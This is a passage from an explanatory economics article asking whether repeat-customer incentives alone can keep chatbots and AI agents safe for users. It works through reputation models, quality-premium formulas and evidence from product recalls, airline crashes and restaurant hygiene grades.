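# Can repeat-customer incentives alone keep AI products safe for users?

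## What is the claim that sellers will not harm their own customers?

The repeat-customer incentive is a seller's interest in keeping buyers alive, satisfied and returning. A restaurant that gives its regulars food poisoning loses them, and probably some of their friends. Market discipline is the pressure a seller faces when buyers leave, pay less or warn others. The seller then improves or shrinks without a judge or an inspector stepping in. People have reasoned this way about bread, medicines and banks, and now do so about chatbots and other AI products, often to argue that governments can leave those products mostly alone.

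The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher and economist. In his best-known sentence, which Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker* reprints, he says we can expect our dinner because of the tradesmen's "regard to their own interest", not their benevolence. That sentence alone supports less than people assume, because the chapter around it, which AdamSmithWorks publishes, is about why strangers trade at all. It explains why butchers sell meat but does not show that the meat will be fresh, since a butcher with bad meat also has an interest in selling it.

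Smith told his students at Glasgow in the 1760s that "a dealer is afraid of losing his character", meaning his good name. Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 5056* (2025) reproduces the passage. Smith reasoned that someone who makes 20 contracts in a day gains less by cheating a neighbour than he would lose by merely appearing to cheat. He expected more trickery where people seldom deal with each other, as ambassadors do. Nations negotiate only two or three times a century, so they can gain more from one successful fraud than from a good reputation.

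Smith went further in the *Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the part headed *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, he attacked the guilds, whose defenders said that long apprenticeships protected the public from bad work. Smith answered that a workman's fear of losing his customers "restrains his frauds and corrects his negligence", and that a guild monopoly weakens this fear because buyers must hire its members however they behave. He also reported no noticeable inconvenience in Scotland during the years when the law regulating the price of bread could not operate there, because Scotland lacked the official who was supposed to run it.

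Anyone can check the price of a loaf at the counter, but the quality of silver is harder to judge. Smith treated silver differently, writing in the same chapter that the sterling mark gives a buyer much more security than any apprenticeship rule. The mark came from assay offices, which tested the metal under statute.

### The strong form, and the AI version

A modern defender of this claim would argue roughly as follows. Most of a successful company's value comes from future sales. The company loses those sales when its product injures or kills a customer, and such harm makes news. As long as future sales are worth more than the money saved by neglecting safety, the company will pay for safety without anyone forcing it to. It also knows its product better than any inspector and can fix a fault in days, while a legislature needs years. This incentive works across borders and doesn't require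 anyone to prove anything in court.

Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, gave this view its purest statement in a 1963 essay, *The Assault on Integrity*. He called the businessman's profit-seeking "the unexcelled protector of the consumer". Regulation, he thought, made matters worse, since an official minimum standard lets a newcomer with no record look as trustworthy as a firm that spent decades earning its name. In October 2008, with the banks failing, Greenspan told a congressional committee that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not protected their own shareholders. (Shareholders, not borrowers, so strictly he was giving up a neighbouring belief.)

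Applied to AI, the claim is that people won't buy a model until it is safe. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca that the main barrier to adopting AI tools is that "people simply don't trust them". He said that tools built for one purpose and tested for reliability and safety would bring "a huge economic boost". Aguirre's institute also campaigns for binding limits on AI, which suggests that a person can believe firmly in the incentive and still want regulators.

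OpenAI made a similar claim in January 2026, when it announced that it would test advertising. According to the trade site CMOtech, the company said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust ahead of revenue. A firm that hopes to serve the same people for decades might well mean this, but the statement alone does not show that it does, because an insincere firm would say the same thing.

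*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist with a Chicago doctorate who has written a free-market textbook, argues that "markets don't magically align our self-interest with the broader good". Its objection concerns costs that fall on bystanders, from a noisy bakery to human extinction, and it does not dispute how the baker treats customers. For users themselves, a more important doubt is that companies earn money from products that *seem* to do what users want, and users cannot always tell whether the products actually do it.

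People slide between three claims in these discussions, and the claims need very different evidence:

1. The incentive exists. A company that hurts its users loses something by it. Hardly anyone disputes this.
2. The incentive does most of the work. Courts and regulators matter, but they mop up what customers miss.
3. The incentive is enough. Take away courts and regulators, and products would still be about as safe as they need to be.

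Of the three claims, only the claim that the incentive is enough gives a reason to do without safety rules and product liability (a seller's legal duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product). It is also the easiest to introduce without support, because evidence that the incentive exists sounds like evidence that it is enough.

A fair standard for "enough" is the level of risk that buyers would accept, at the price, if they knew what it was. It cannot be no harm at all, since people buy motorcycles and ladders knowing that some riders crash and some ladders slip. Nearly every market we can observe already has courts and inspectors, so we can learn little from a well-behaved butcher today about what the fear of losing customers would achieve by itself. We can learn much more from markets where the law was absent, weak or late.

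### What buyers can find out

A seller has reason to fear losing customers only over things those customers can discover. The economist Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search goods from experience goods. A search good is one whose quality buyers can judge before paying, such as a coat they can try on. An experience good is one whose quality they learn by using it. Nelson's example was canned tuna, because the easiest way to compare brands is to eat some. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can see that the car runs again but never learns whether it needed the new part.

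The repeat-customer incentive works best for experience goods. Shoppers hardly need it for goods they can inspect before buying, such as a coat. It is weak for credence goods, because nothing happens that would make a cheated buyer leave. Most products mix all three kinds of quality, and so do chatbots. A user can judge a chatbot's tone in a minute and test its code by running it, but may never know whether it explained a blood test correctly.

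George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad used cars) showed that a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not. Suppose that cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality *x*, and that a buyer values the same car at 1.5*x*. Every car should sell, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But buyers cannot see *x*. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. That car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*. If the price falls, the better cars leave the market, and the average remaining car is again worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. In this extreme version, no car sells at any price.

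Caution raises the same problem as quality. A company that spends heavily on protections its customers cannot see has to recover the cost, and a rival that skips them can charge less for what looks like the same product.

Akerlof named repeat business as one remedy for the lemons problem, along with guarantees and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. He pointed out that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by refusing everything else the company makes. He thought this was why hamburger chains lined the highways between cities, because a traveller who will never return to a local diner will still come across the chain elsewhere. A brand helps only if customers eventually notice that they got a lemon, so it protects buyers of hamburgers much more than buyers of credence goods.

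### Consumer AI products and who pays for them

Three kinds of product matter here. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions, write and code on almost any subject. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Agents carry out tasks for the user. According to the research firm Sacra, OpenAI's Dots work across a person's connected applications and keep working after the chat ends. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting some US subscribers' Dots buy things. The user approves each purchase with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the agent never receives the real card number. These are sensible precautions, and the card networks, which are partners in the scheme, have their own reasons to want them.

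The categories overlap, because many people use a general chatbot as an adviser and some use it as a companion. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports that requests for guidance make up about 28% of ChatGPT conversations, the same share as writing, and describes a gradual shift from work towards personal matters.

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). That same month, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that this figure is monthly and rose by 350 million in a year. It is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure,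 and an unknown number of people use both. Agents are newer and have fewer users. OpenAI's had passed 10 million weekly users by July, according to company figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Dedicated companion services also have fewer users than the big chatbots; Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025.

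Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculated that just over 100 million subscribers pay, including business accounts, or about one in twelve weekly users. The free version and the $8-a-month Go plan carry advertising. The more expensive plans do not, under the OpenAI policy that Willison (2026) quoted in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. OpenAI is shifting towards advertising. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, reported that most of the company's revenue had come from $20 subscriptions for three years, but that it expected tens of millions of those subscribers to switch to the cheaper plan in 2026. The company hoped to earn more by showing advertisements to a bigger audience.

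This complicates the comparison with the butcher, whose customer both pays for the dinner and eats it. When a free user opens ChatGPT, the paying customer is the advertiser. OpenAI still wants the user to come back, because without users it has nothing to sell advertisers, but its incentive to keep any one of them is weak. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), from a service with more than 1 billion weekly users. That is very roughly a dollar a year for each free user, compared with $240 from someone on the $20-a-month plan. The dollar figure will soon be too low, because advertising revenue was growing fast and many countries had no advertisements yet. Even so, losing one free user costs the company almost nothing. Free users have to leave in large numbers, or frighten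 off others, to put pressure on the company.

### What "safe for users" means

Five kinds of harm to the user count here. Physical harm is injury, illness or death from acting on what the product said or from what it did, such as when a user takes the wrong dose of a drug on its advice. Self-harm covers suicide and self-injury that the product encouraged, assisted or failed to respond to despite clear signs. Delusion means that conversations feed a false belief, such as that the user has a cosmic mission or is the target of a plot, until it damages the user's life. Dependence is use that the person wants to cut back but cannot, or that crowds out sleep, work and other people. Bad advice is the broadest category and probably the most common. It covers wrong guidance on money, law, health or relationships that does the user some harm short of injury. It also includes foolish purchases made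 by an AI agent, since the agent is in effect acting on its own bad advice.

These harms differ in how easily the user notices them. Someone who loses money on a bad tip may well find out and be angry. A deluded user may think the chatbot is the only one who understands them, and a dependent user, by definition, keeps coming back. The user also may not be the buyer, as when a child talks to a companion chatbot on a parent's subscription.

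Harm to people other than the user is a separate question. The target of a scam email that a chatbot helped to write, or a woman whose photograph a stranger turned into a fake nude, may never have used the product and so cannot stop using it in response. Some cases involve both kinds of harm. If a deluded user attacks a relative, the delusion is a failure of user safety and the relative's injuries are harm to someone else.

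## How much future business must be at stake before a seller pays for safety?

A seller loses money when a customer leaves only if it was making a profit on that customer. This is a problem for anyone who expects competition to keep products safe, because competition pushes prices down towards cost and leaves sellers with less to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much a seller must stand to lose before the fear of losing customers is enough by itself to make it keep its promises about quality. They assumed that no court or regulator would enforce those promises.

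### Why a fully competitive price invites cheating

Suppose a product costs $10 to make safely and $8 to make unsafely, and buyers can't tell the two versions apart before they pay. Both costs include an ordinary return on the owner's money. Competition has driven the price of the safe version down to $10.

At the fully competitive price, an honest seller never earns anything above cost. A seller who ships the unsafe version and calls it safe makes an extra $2 on each sale. Next month every buyer knows, and nobody buys from that seller again, but the seller loses no profit because those sales would only have covered their costs. So a seller at this price always gains by cheating.

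Buyers can work this out too and will pay only $8, so the safe version disappears from the market, much as good cars do in Akerlof's model. No seller deceives anyone here. People know the product is unsafe and buy it because they can't get the safe one.

Klein and Leffler's remedy is a price above cost. At $10.50, an honest seller makes 50 cents a month on each customer for as long as the customer keeps coming, while a seller who cheats makes $2.50 once. The quality premium is the margin above cost that makes honest selling worth more than cheating once. Klein and Leffler likened it to "protection money" that consumers pay.

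A higher price also raises the reward for cheating, so there may be no price high enough to prevent it. They found that there usually is one, unless a cheating firm can expand its output enormously. At an interest rate of 5% per period, a sufficient premium exists as long as the extra output from cheating is no more than 20 times what the firm would otherwise have produced. Their example of a product that fails this test is privately issued money, because the issuer could print almost any amount for next to nothing. Software is closer to money than to most physical goods in this respect, but every chatbot answer uses some computing power, and a company that has to cut its price to attract more users can't expand without limit.

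The premium looks like easy profit, so it attracts new firms. They can't win customers by undercutting, because buyers take a price below the honest level as a sign that the product is the unsafe version. Instead, they compete by spending money on things that become worthless if the firm loses its reputation, such as a logo, an expensive sign or celebrity advertisements. Klein and Leffler treated this spending as collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats. On this view, a data centre is weaker collateral than a brand, because a disgraced AI company could rent its computers to others.

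Their argument rests on some generous assumptions:

- Buyers know which firm made the product.
- News of cheating reaches every buyer before the next purchase, and nobody forgets it.
- A firm that buyers have abandoned cannot come back to the same industry under a new name.
- Buyers expect the firm to stay in business indefinitely.
- Buyers know what the safe and unsafe versions cost to make, so they can tell whether the margin is big enough.
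- Managers care only about money and place no value on honesty.

All but the last of these assumptions make the incentive look stronger than it is in practice. The last makes it look weaker, since some managers have a conscience. Klein and Leffler relaxed the assumption about costs, because a high price may reflect either a high profit margin or inefficient production. In a later model, *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, efficient firms spend conspicuously to show buyers that they are efficient.

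Klein and Leffler thought that government quality standards might be a cheaper way to get good products than relying on the market when cheating is very profitable and contracts are expensive to write. MacLeod (2006) reviewed later work in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* and found that the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on the type of good and is generally not the most efficient arrangement.

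### Putting a number on the premium

The economist Carl Shapiro derived a formula for the premium in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission that became a journal article in 1983. He imagined a seller who makes one unit per period, promises quality q and charges price p. The minimum quality the law allows is q₀, the cost of making a unit of each quality is c, and the interest rate per period is r. Buyers learn the true quality one period after the sale.

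A cheat collects p(q) − c(q₀) once and then leaves the market. An honest seller collects p(q) − c(q) now and in every later period, and that stream is worth (1 + r)/r times a single period's profit. Honesty therefore pays if

(1 + r)/r × [p(q) − c(q)] ≥ p(q) − c(q₀).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

p(q) ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

Competition from newcomers stops the price from going any higher. A newcomer has no record, so buyers will pay only c(q₀) at first, while the newcomer spends c(q) to prove itself. It loses the difference once and earns p(q) − c(q) in every period after that. If the price were above the honest minimum, this would be a profitable investment and more firms would make it. The two conditions together leave only one possible price:

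**p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]**

The last term is the quality premium. It is simply interest on the money that the seller could have saved by cheating.

Shapiro then added a detection lag, the time between a sale and the moment buyers learn that the product was harmful. If the lag is n periods, a seller who cheats can collect the full price for n periods before anyone leaves, and r in the formula becomes (1 + r)ⁿ − 1. If instead buyers fail to observe the true quality with probability g in each period, r becomes r/(1 − g).

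Take the $10 and $8 versions again, with interest at 1% a month:

| When buyers find out | r becomes | Quality premium | Price of the safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next month | 1% | $0.02 | $10.02 |
| After 60 months | 81.7% | $1.63 | $11.63 |
| The next month, but they observe only one harm in 20 | 20% | $0.40 | $10.40 |
| After 60 months, and then only one harm in 20 | 116% | $2.32 | $12.32 |

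The bottom row combines the two adjustments, which extends Shapiro's formulas. With fast and certain detection, the premium needed to keep a seller honest is two cents, so it's easy to see why people who think about restaurants find the repeat-customer incentive convincing. A five-year lag makes the premium about 80 times as large. Missing 19 harms out of 20 raises it less than the lag does, because a seller who cheats every month risks getting caught each time and lasts 20 months on average. As g approaches 1, the premium grows without limit, and at 1, the case of a pure credence good, no price keeps the seller honest.

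A large premium can stop people from buying a safe product even if they are able to pay it. Suppose buyers value the safe version at $3 more than the unsafe one, and it costs only $2 more to make, so it is worth making. Its price must also include a premium that keeps the seller honest, and that premium grows with the time it takes to detect an unsafe product. If detection comes the next month, the safe version sells for $2.02 more than the unsafe one, and people buy it. If detection takes five years, it would have to sell for $3.63 more, and the same people choose the unsafe version.

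The formula also shows how a legal minimum standard can support reputation rather than replace it. If the law bans the $8 version and the worst legal product costs $9.50 to make, cheating saves only 50 cents, and the five-year premium drops from $1.63 to about 41 cents. Shapiro showed that such a standard helps buyers who want high quality but hurts some who would have preferred the cheap version. He found that the best standard would still ban some products people want to buy.

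Real sellers have more choices than safe and unsafe. In his doctoral thesis, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) studied a monopolist who can adjust quality continuously, and he counted safety, meaning the chance of no accident, as one kind of quality. Such a firm always chooses lower quality than it would if buyers could see what they were getting, and the more slowly buyers learn, the lower the quality it chooses. So when detection is poor, the theory mostly predicts products somewhat less safe than buyers would want, and it predicts a market full of junk only at the extreme.

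### What a death costs the seller

The formula is hard to apply to a real company because outsiders rarely know how much money the unsafe version would have saved. A cruder calculation that needs less information compares the business a company loses when a customer dies with what preventing that death is worth to the people at risk.

A customer who pays $20 a month and stays for five years brings in $1,200. US agencies measure the benefit of preventing a death using the value of a statistical life, which adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk and is not a price for any particular person. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. That is the total if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000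 chance of dying, which would prevent one expected death.

A seller would have to lose roughly 11,800 customers over each death ($14.2 million divided by $1,200) before lost business alone gave it as much reason to prevent that death as a regulator would see. Losing only the customer who died gives the seller less than a ten-thousandth of that reason.

The figure of 11,800 is rough and probably too low, because it counts revenue, and a company loses only the profit on that revenue. If half of the $20 goes on running the service, the number doubles to about 23,700. Discounting future payments at 1% a month would raise it by about another third. Some economists, however, would put a lower value on the life. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in a Federal Register notice (2026), cited a median of about $7 million from studies of American markets, which would lower the number to 5,800.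 The same notice withdrew 2024 guidance that had valued the lives of minors at twice those of adults, or up to $26 million. At $26 million, about 21,700 customers would have to leave over the death of a child. None of these choices changes the order of magnitude much, and none includes lawsuits, which can add to what the seller pays.

For a famous company, 11,800 cancellations is a small number, only about one in 8,500 of ChatGPT's paying subscribers. If a widely reported death drove away one subscriber in a thousand, the company would lose $120 million in future revenue, more than eight times the value that regulators would put on preventing the death. The risk of losing customers could then make a company more careful than the law would require, at least about the kinds of death that make headlines.

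For an obscure app with 5,000 subscribers at the same price, future payments add up to $6 million. Even if a death drove every subscriber away, the company would lose less than half of $14.2 million, and newspapers probably wouldn't report the death anyway. The company would therefore spend too little on safety even if it were perfectly rational, fully informed about its own risks and very afraid of bad publicity.

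The famous company's advantage depends on publicity, though. If people trace only one death in 20 to the product, about 237,000 subscribers have to leave over that death to make up for the 19 that nobody traced. A large service also has many deaths among its users from all causes, and stories about chatbots become less newsworthy as they accumulate. Losing free users costs the company very little. If each brings in a dollar a year in advertising, 2.8 million of them would have to leave over each death.

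Klein and Leffler, like Akerlof, thought that a firm with many products has more to lose, because buyers let down by one product can stop buying the others. People who became afraid of Gemini might also drop Google's email, though moving years of email is a lot of trouble and it seems unlikely that many would.

### Sellers who plan to leave, and sellers who are growing

A seller who is about to close has no future business to lose. Klein and Leffler showed that if everyone knows the closing date, the seller has no reason to be honest even long before it. The seller will cheat in the final month, so buyers will pay only for the unsafe version that month. Honesty in the month before therefore can't earn the seller anything later, so the seller cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. If buyers know only that the firm will close some day, a price premium can still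 keep the seller honest.

The premium must be much larger, however, if the seller might go out of business and problems take years to detect. Suppose a start-up has a 2% chance of closing each month whatever it does, or roughly one chance in five over a year. That risk reduces the value of future customers, as a higher interest rate would. If problems are detected the next month, the premium rises from 2 cents to about 6 cents, which hardly matters. If detection takes five years, it rises from $1.63 to $10.21, and the safe version would have to sell for about twice what it costs to make. It is therefore reasonable to rely on a young company to prevent harms that show up quickly, but not harms that take years to appear, even if its founders don't plan to disappear.

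A seller can also lower quality gradually. In his thesis, Shapiro found that a firm may prefer to run down a good reputation if buyers learn slowly or interest rates are high. It may not drop to the worst quality at once, because keeping some quality slows the loss of its good name. Customers would then see the product get slightly worse each year, and they might find it hard to tell when the firm stopped trying to maintain quality.

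Growth can strengthen or weaken a seller's incentive to pay for safety. A company that expects more sales next year has more to protect. If its sales grow by half a percent a month and every new customer knows its record, the five-year premium in the example falls from $1.63 to about 69 cents. But Klein and Leffler also noted that a steady supply of new customers who don't know the company's record makes cheating more profitable, since they replace the ones who leave. Which effect is larger depends on what new customers know. Nearly all of the Gemini app's new users had surely heard of Google, but far fewer can have known anything about how its chatbot had treated earlier users.

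### When sellers share a reputation

The discussion so far has assumed that buyers know which seller to blame, but often they know only the group the seller belongs to. A shopper can see that an apple came from Washington state but not which orchard grew it. Sellers in such a group share a collective reputation, so one seller's cheating hurts all of them. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, compared this kind of reputation to a common resource such as a fishery. A grower who sells poor apples under the Washington name keeps all the money saved on quality, while all the growers share the damage to the name.

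When 50 equal growers share a reputation, one who cheats on quality bears about a fiftieth of the loss. Winfree and McCluskey showed that each firm's incentive to provide quality therefore weakens as the group grows. They took this as support for minimum quality standards, which would in effect stop members from profiting by damaging the shared reputation.

Groups can also struggle to regain a good reputation. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) studied groups whose members' past conduct is only partly visible to others, so newcomers inherit the suspicion their elders earned. A newcomer nobody trusts gains little from honesty and so may as well cheat, which confirms the suspicion. In Tirole's example, which he did not present as a general law, one burst of corruption can leave a society permanently corrupt, while a single crackdown has no lasting effect.

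Sharing a name doesn't always hurt buyers. *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation* describes groups whose members know a good deal about each other's quality. A larger group of this kind can sustain a common reputation when trades are frequent and news spreads fast, and making every product traceable can weaken the incentive to maintain quality.

Chatbots probably fall somewhere in between. A person who gets dangerous advice may conclude that AI in general is unreliable and tell friends so, in which case one careless company hurts the careful ones. The large companies are few and watch each other closely, so each has a stake in the industry's reputation. The many small app makers have hardly any, and some of them use another company's model, which makes it even harder to know whom to blame.

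### Six conditions

These models contain the answer to when the fear of losing customers protects buyers. Each assumption that they need, or each quantity that has to stay small, becomes a condition that one can check in an actual market:

1. **Buyers notice the harm.** When they usually miss it, g is close to 1 and the premium becomes too large for anyone to pay.
2. **Buyers can trace the harm to the product and the seller.** This is attribution. Shapiro's thesis gives the case of a car that comes through a crash well: the owner can't tell whether the car was strong or the crash was mild. Without attribution the seller loses nothing, or shares the loss with everybody else in the trade.
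3. **They do so soon.** The premium grows with the detection lag, and it grows especially fast for a firm that may not be around in five years.
4. **Other buyers hear about it and can switch.** Klein and Leffler assumed that everyone hears and leaves. A single lost customer, at $1,200, is far too little.
5. **The seller has enough future profit to lose.** It needs a margin on each customer, many customers and an expectation of staying in business.
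6. **What brings buyers back is not what harms them.**

The first five are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A very profitable company may stay careful even though buyers trace only some of the harm back to it. A street stall with thin margins may also stay careful, because its regulars would know about any harm by the next morning.

Klein and Leffler did not list the sixth, because buyers in their model always leave a seller who supplies something worse than promised, and Shapiro defined quality as something every buyer wants more of. Neither model covers a product that harms people by making them want to use it more. For a seller of such a product, a customer's future payments are a reason to cause the harm, and a higher margin or more loyal customers strengthen that reason.

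## When do returning customers keep ordinary legal products safe?

In September 1982 someone in the Chicago area put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller sold by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, and seven people who took them died. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5%, according to Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles, brought Tylenol back in tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons for free bottles. By late December Tylenol's share was back to 24%.

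All six conditions held in the Tylenol poisonings. The victims collapsed quickly, investigators traced the deaths to the capsules within days, and television covered the story widely. Shops had other painkillers on the same shelf. The brand was profitable enough to be worth saving, and the cyanide had nothing to do with why people bought Tylenol.

But Johnson & Johnson hadn't poisoned anyone. Investigators believed the killer had tampered with bottles after they reached the shops. The case shows that buyers will drop a suspect product very quickly and that a company will spend heavily to win them back. It is weaker evidence that fear of losing buyers makes a company careful beforehand, since neither Tylenol nor most other non-prescription medicines had tamper-resistant packaging before the deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, made such packaging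 compulsory that November, so Tylenol's rivals had to pay for it too.

Polinsky and Shavell list many similar collapses in sales. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after bacteria in its juice killed one person and made about 60 ill. Perrier's share of the British market fell from 32% to 17% in the month after the company announced that its water contained benzene. Audi sold 74,000 cars in the US in 1985 and fewer than 23,000 in 1988, after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. A government study later attributed the acceleration to the drivers, so Audi may have lost those sales over a defect that didn't exist.

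Sales fell in all these cases, which Polinsky and Shavell chose to show that sales can fall. They were arguing that lawsuits add little safety for widely sold products, a claim other legal scholars dispute. They accept that buyers respond less when a harm is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product. The economist Viscusi adds that people tend to overestimate small risks from products but are more likely to underestimate hidden ones.

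Buyers also reward safety. Volvo can charge more for its cars, apparently because they do well in crash tests. Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting a parachute that lowers the whole plane. Both companies' buyers could check the safety feature, or someone else's test of it, before paying.

### Car recalls and share prices

Famous disasters are a biased sample, so economists have also studied how a company's share price changes when it recalls a product. If investors expect customers to leave, the company should lose more market value than the recall costs. Economists estimate the loss in value with an event study, which subtracts the return the shares would normally have earned from their actual return around the announcement.

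Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman's 1985 study of drug and car recalls, the best known of its kind, found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recall. Competitors' shareholders lost money too, as one would expect if the sellers partly share a reputation. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018) puts the average loss for cars at 2.48% of the share price over 11 trading days. Later writers disagree on how that compares with the direct costs. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) puts the loss at nearly seven times the direct costs, and *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) puts it at twelve times.

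The result did not hold up well for cars. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reanalyzed the data, correcting the classification of some recalls and dropping any that overlapped with another. Stephan reports that the average loss across the remaining 29 recalls was 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Marcus and Bromiley examined 119 major recalls by the four large American carmakers, from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. Shares fell 0.72% more than expected over the day before the announcement and the day of it. They then rose 0.89% over the fifth and sixth trading days afterwards, and had recovered nearly all of the loss by the eighth. The rebound may have been chance. Chrysler, which came close to bankruptcy in those years, accounted for much of the average fall. Its shares fell 1.09% on the day of a recall, compared with 0.06% for General Motors.

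Marcus and Bromiley also examined what managers could learn from share prices after a recall. Shares did better than normal after nearly 40% of the recalls. On 56% of the announcement days, the *Wall Street Journal* carried other news about the same company, so a manager who saw the shares drop couldn't be sure the recall was the cause. Managers can therefore learn very little from share prices even if recalls lower them on average.

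Stephan's undergraduate thesis used a larger sample, 201 recalls of more than 250,000 cars each between 1980 and 2016, and found no average effect. It left out Chrysler, whose ownership kept changing and which had the biggest losses in the earlier data. The thesis's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points for the 11-day period. That rules out a typical loss of 2.48% in this sample, but not one of 0.3%, which would still be $150 million for a company worth $50 billion.

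Even the larger estimates do not imply that reputation is enough. Jovanovic built a model around Jarrell and Peltzman's multiple of twelve and estimated that reputation made up about 8.3% of the value of firms making transport equipment between 1978 and 2007. In the model, this gives firms far too little reason to prevent defects, and buyers get 26% of the benefit they would get if contracts could specify quality. Jovanovic calculates that to close the gap, a government would have to tax each recall at about 60% of an average firm's value and subsidize production. The model assumes that the law makes sellers fully compensate buyers for defects. It also assumes that individual buyers never return to the same seller, so reputation works only through the public record of recalls.

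In practice, too, the repeat-customer incentive relies heavily on the law. A 1966 law requires American carmakers to tell owners about safety defects, and a 1974 amendment requires them to repair those defects for free. A federal agency can order a recall if a company doesn't act. Without that law, many owners would never learn that a crash came from a faulty part. Even when owners learn of a defect, they can't easily switch to a company that never has recalls, because recalls are so common. The free repair may also reassure them as much as the defect worries them.

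### Air crashes

Repeat business should give airlines as strong an incentive to keep customers safe as it gives any industry. News of a plane crash spreads within hours, investigators usually find the cause, and travellers on most busy routes can choose another airline. Airlines also have a lot of future business to lose, and the risk of a crash is not part of what brings passengers back.

Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied crashes by American airlines between 1960 and 1985 and found that shareholders lost about 1% of the company's value after a serious crash. The average loss was $4.5 million in 1985 dollars, or roughly $13 million today, which is a little less than the US Department of Transportation's value for preventing a single death. They found little or no fall in bookings after crashes before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes, and only weak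 evidence of a fall after crashes in later years.

In a 1989 study, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated airline crashes by cause. Share prices fell noticeably when the airline was at fault and hardly at all when it wasn't, so investors were at least penalising the right companies. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the drop, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damage to the airline's reputation.

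A small penalty doesn't easily explain how safe airlines have become. Airlines also have government inspectors, independent crash investigators, insurers and pilots who would die in the same accident, which surely explains part of their safety. Passengers who know about the inspectors may reasonably treat one crash as bad luck and keep flying with the same company. They might react much more strongly if nobody was checking, so the small penalty under regulation doesn't prove that the incentive would be equally weak without it.

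An airline can also abandon a damaged name. In May 1996, a plane operated by ValuJet, a low-fare American airline, crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. Regulators grounded the airline the following month. In 1997 it bought a smaller airline called AirTran and took that name. Klein and Leffler had assumed that a disgraced firm could not return to the same industry under another name.

### Clean kitchens in Los Angeles

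Restaurants are a common example of the repeat-customer incentive, and economists had a chance to test it in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station showed three nights of hidden-camera footage from filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window with the result of their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but restaurants had never had to show customers the results.

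In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie matched inspections from 1996 to 1998 with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants, and compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

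The 20% figure became famous. Nearly 30 places, including New York, Seattle and South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the adoption debates they could identify.

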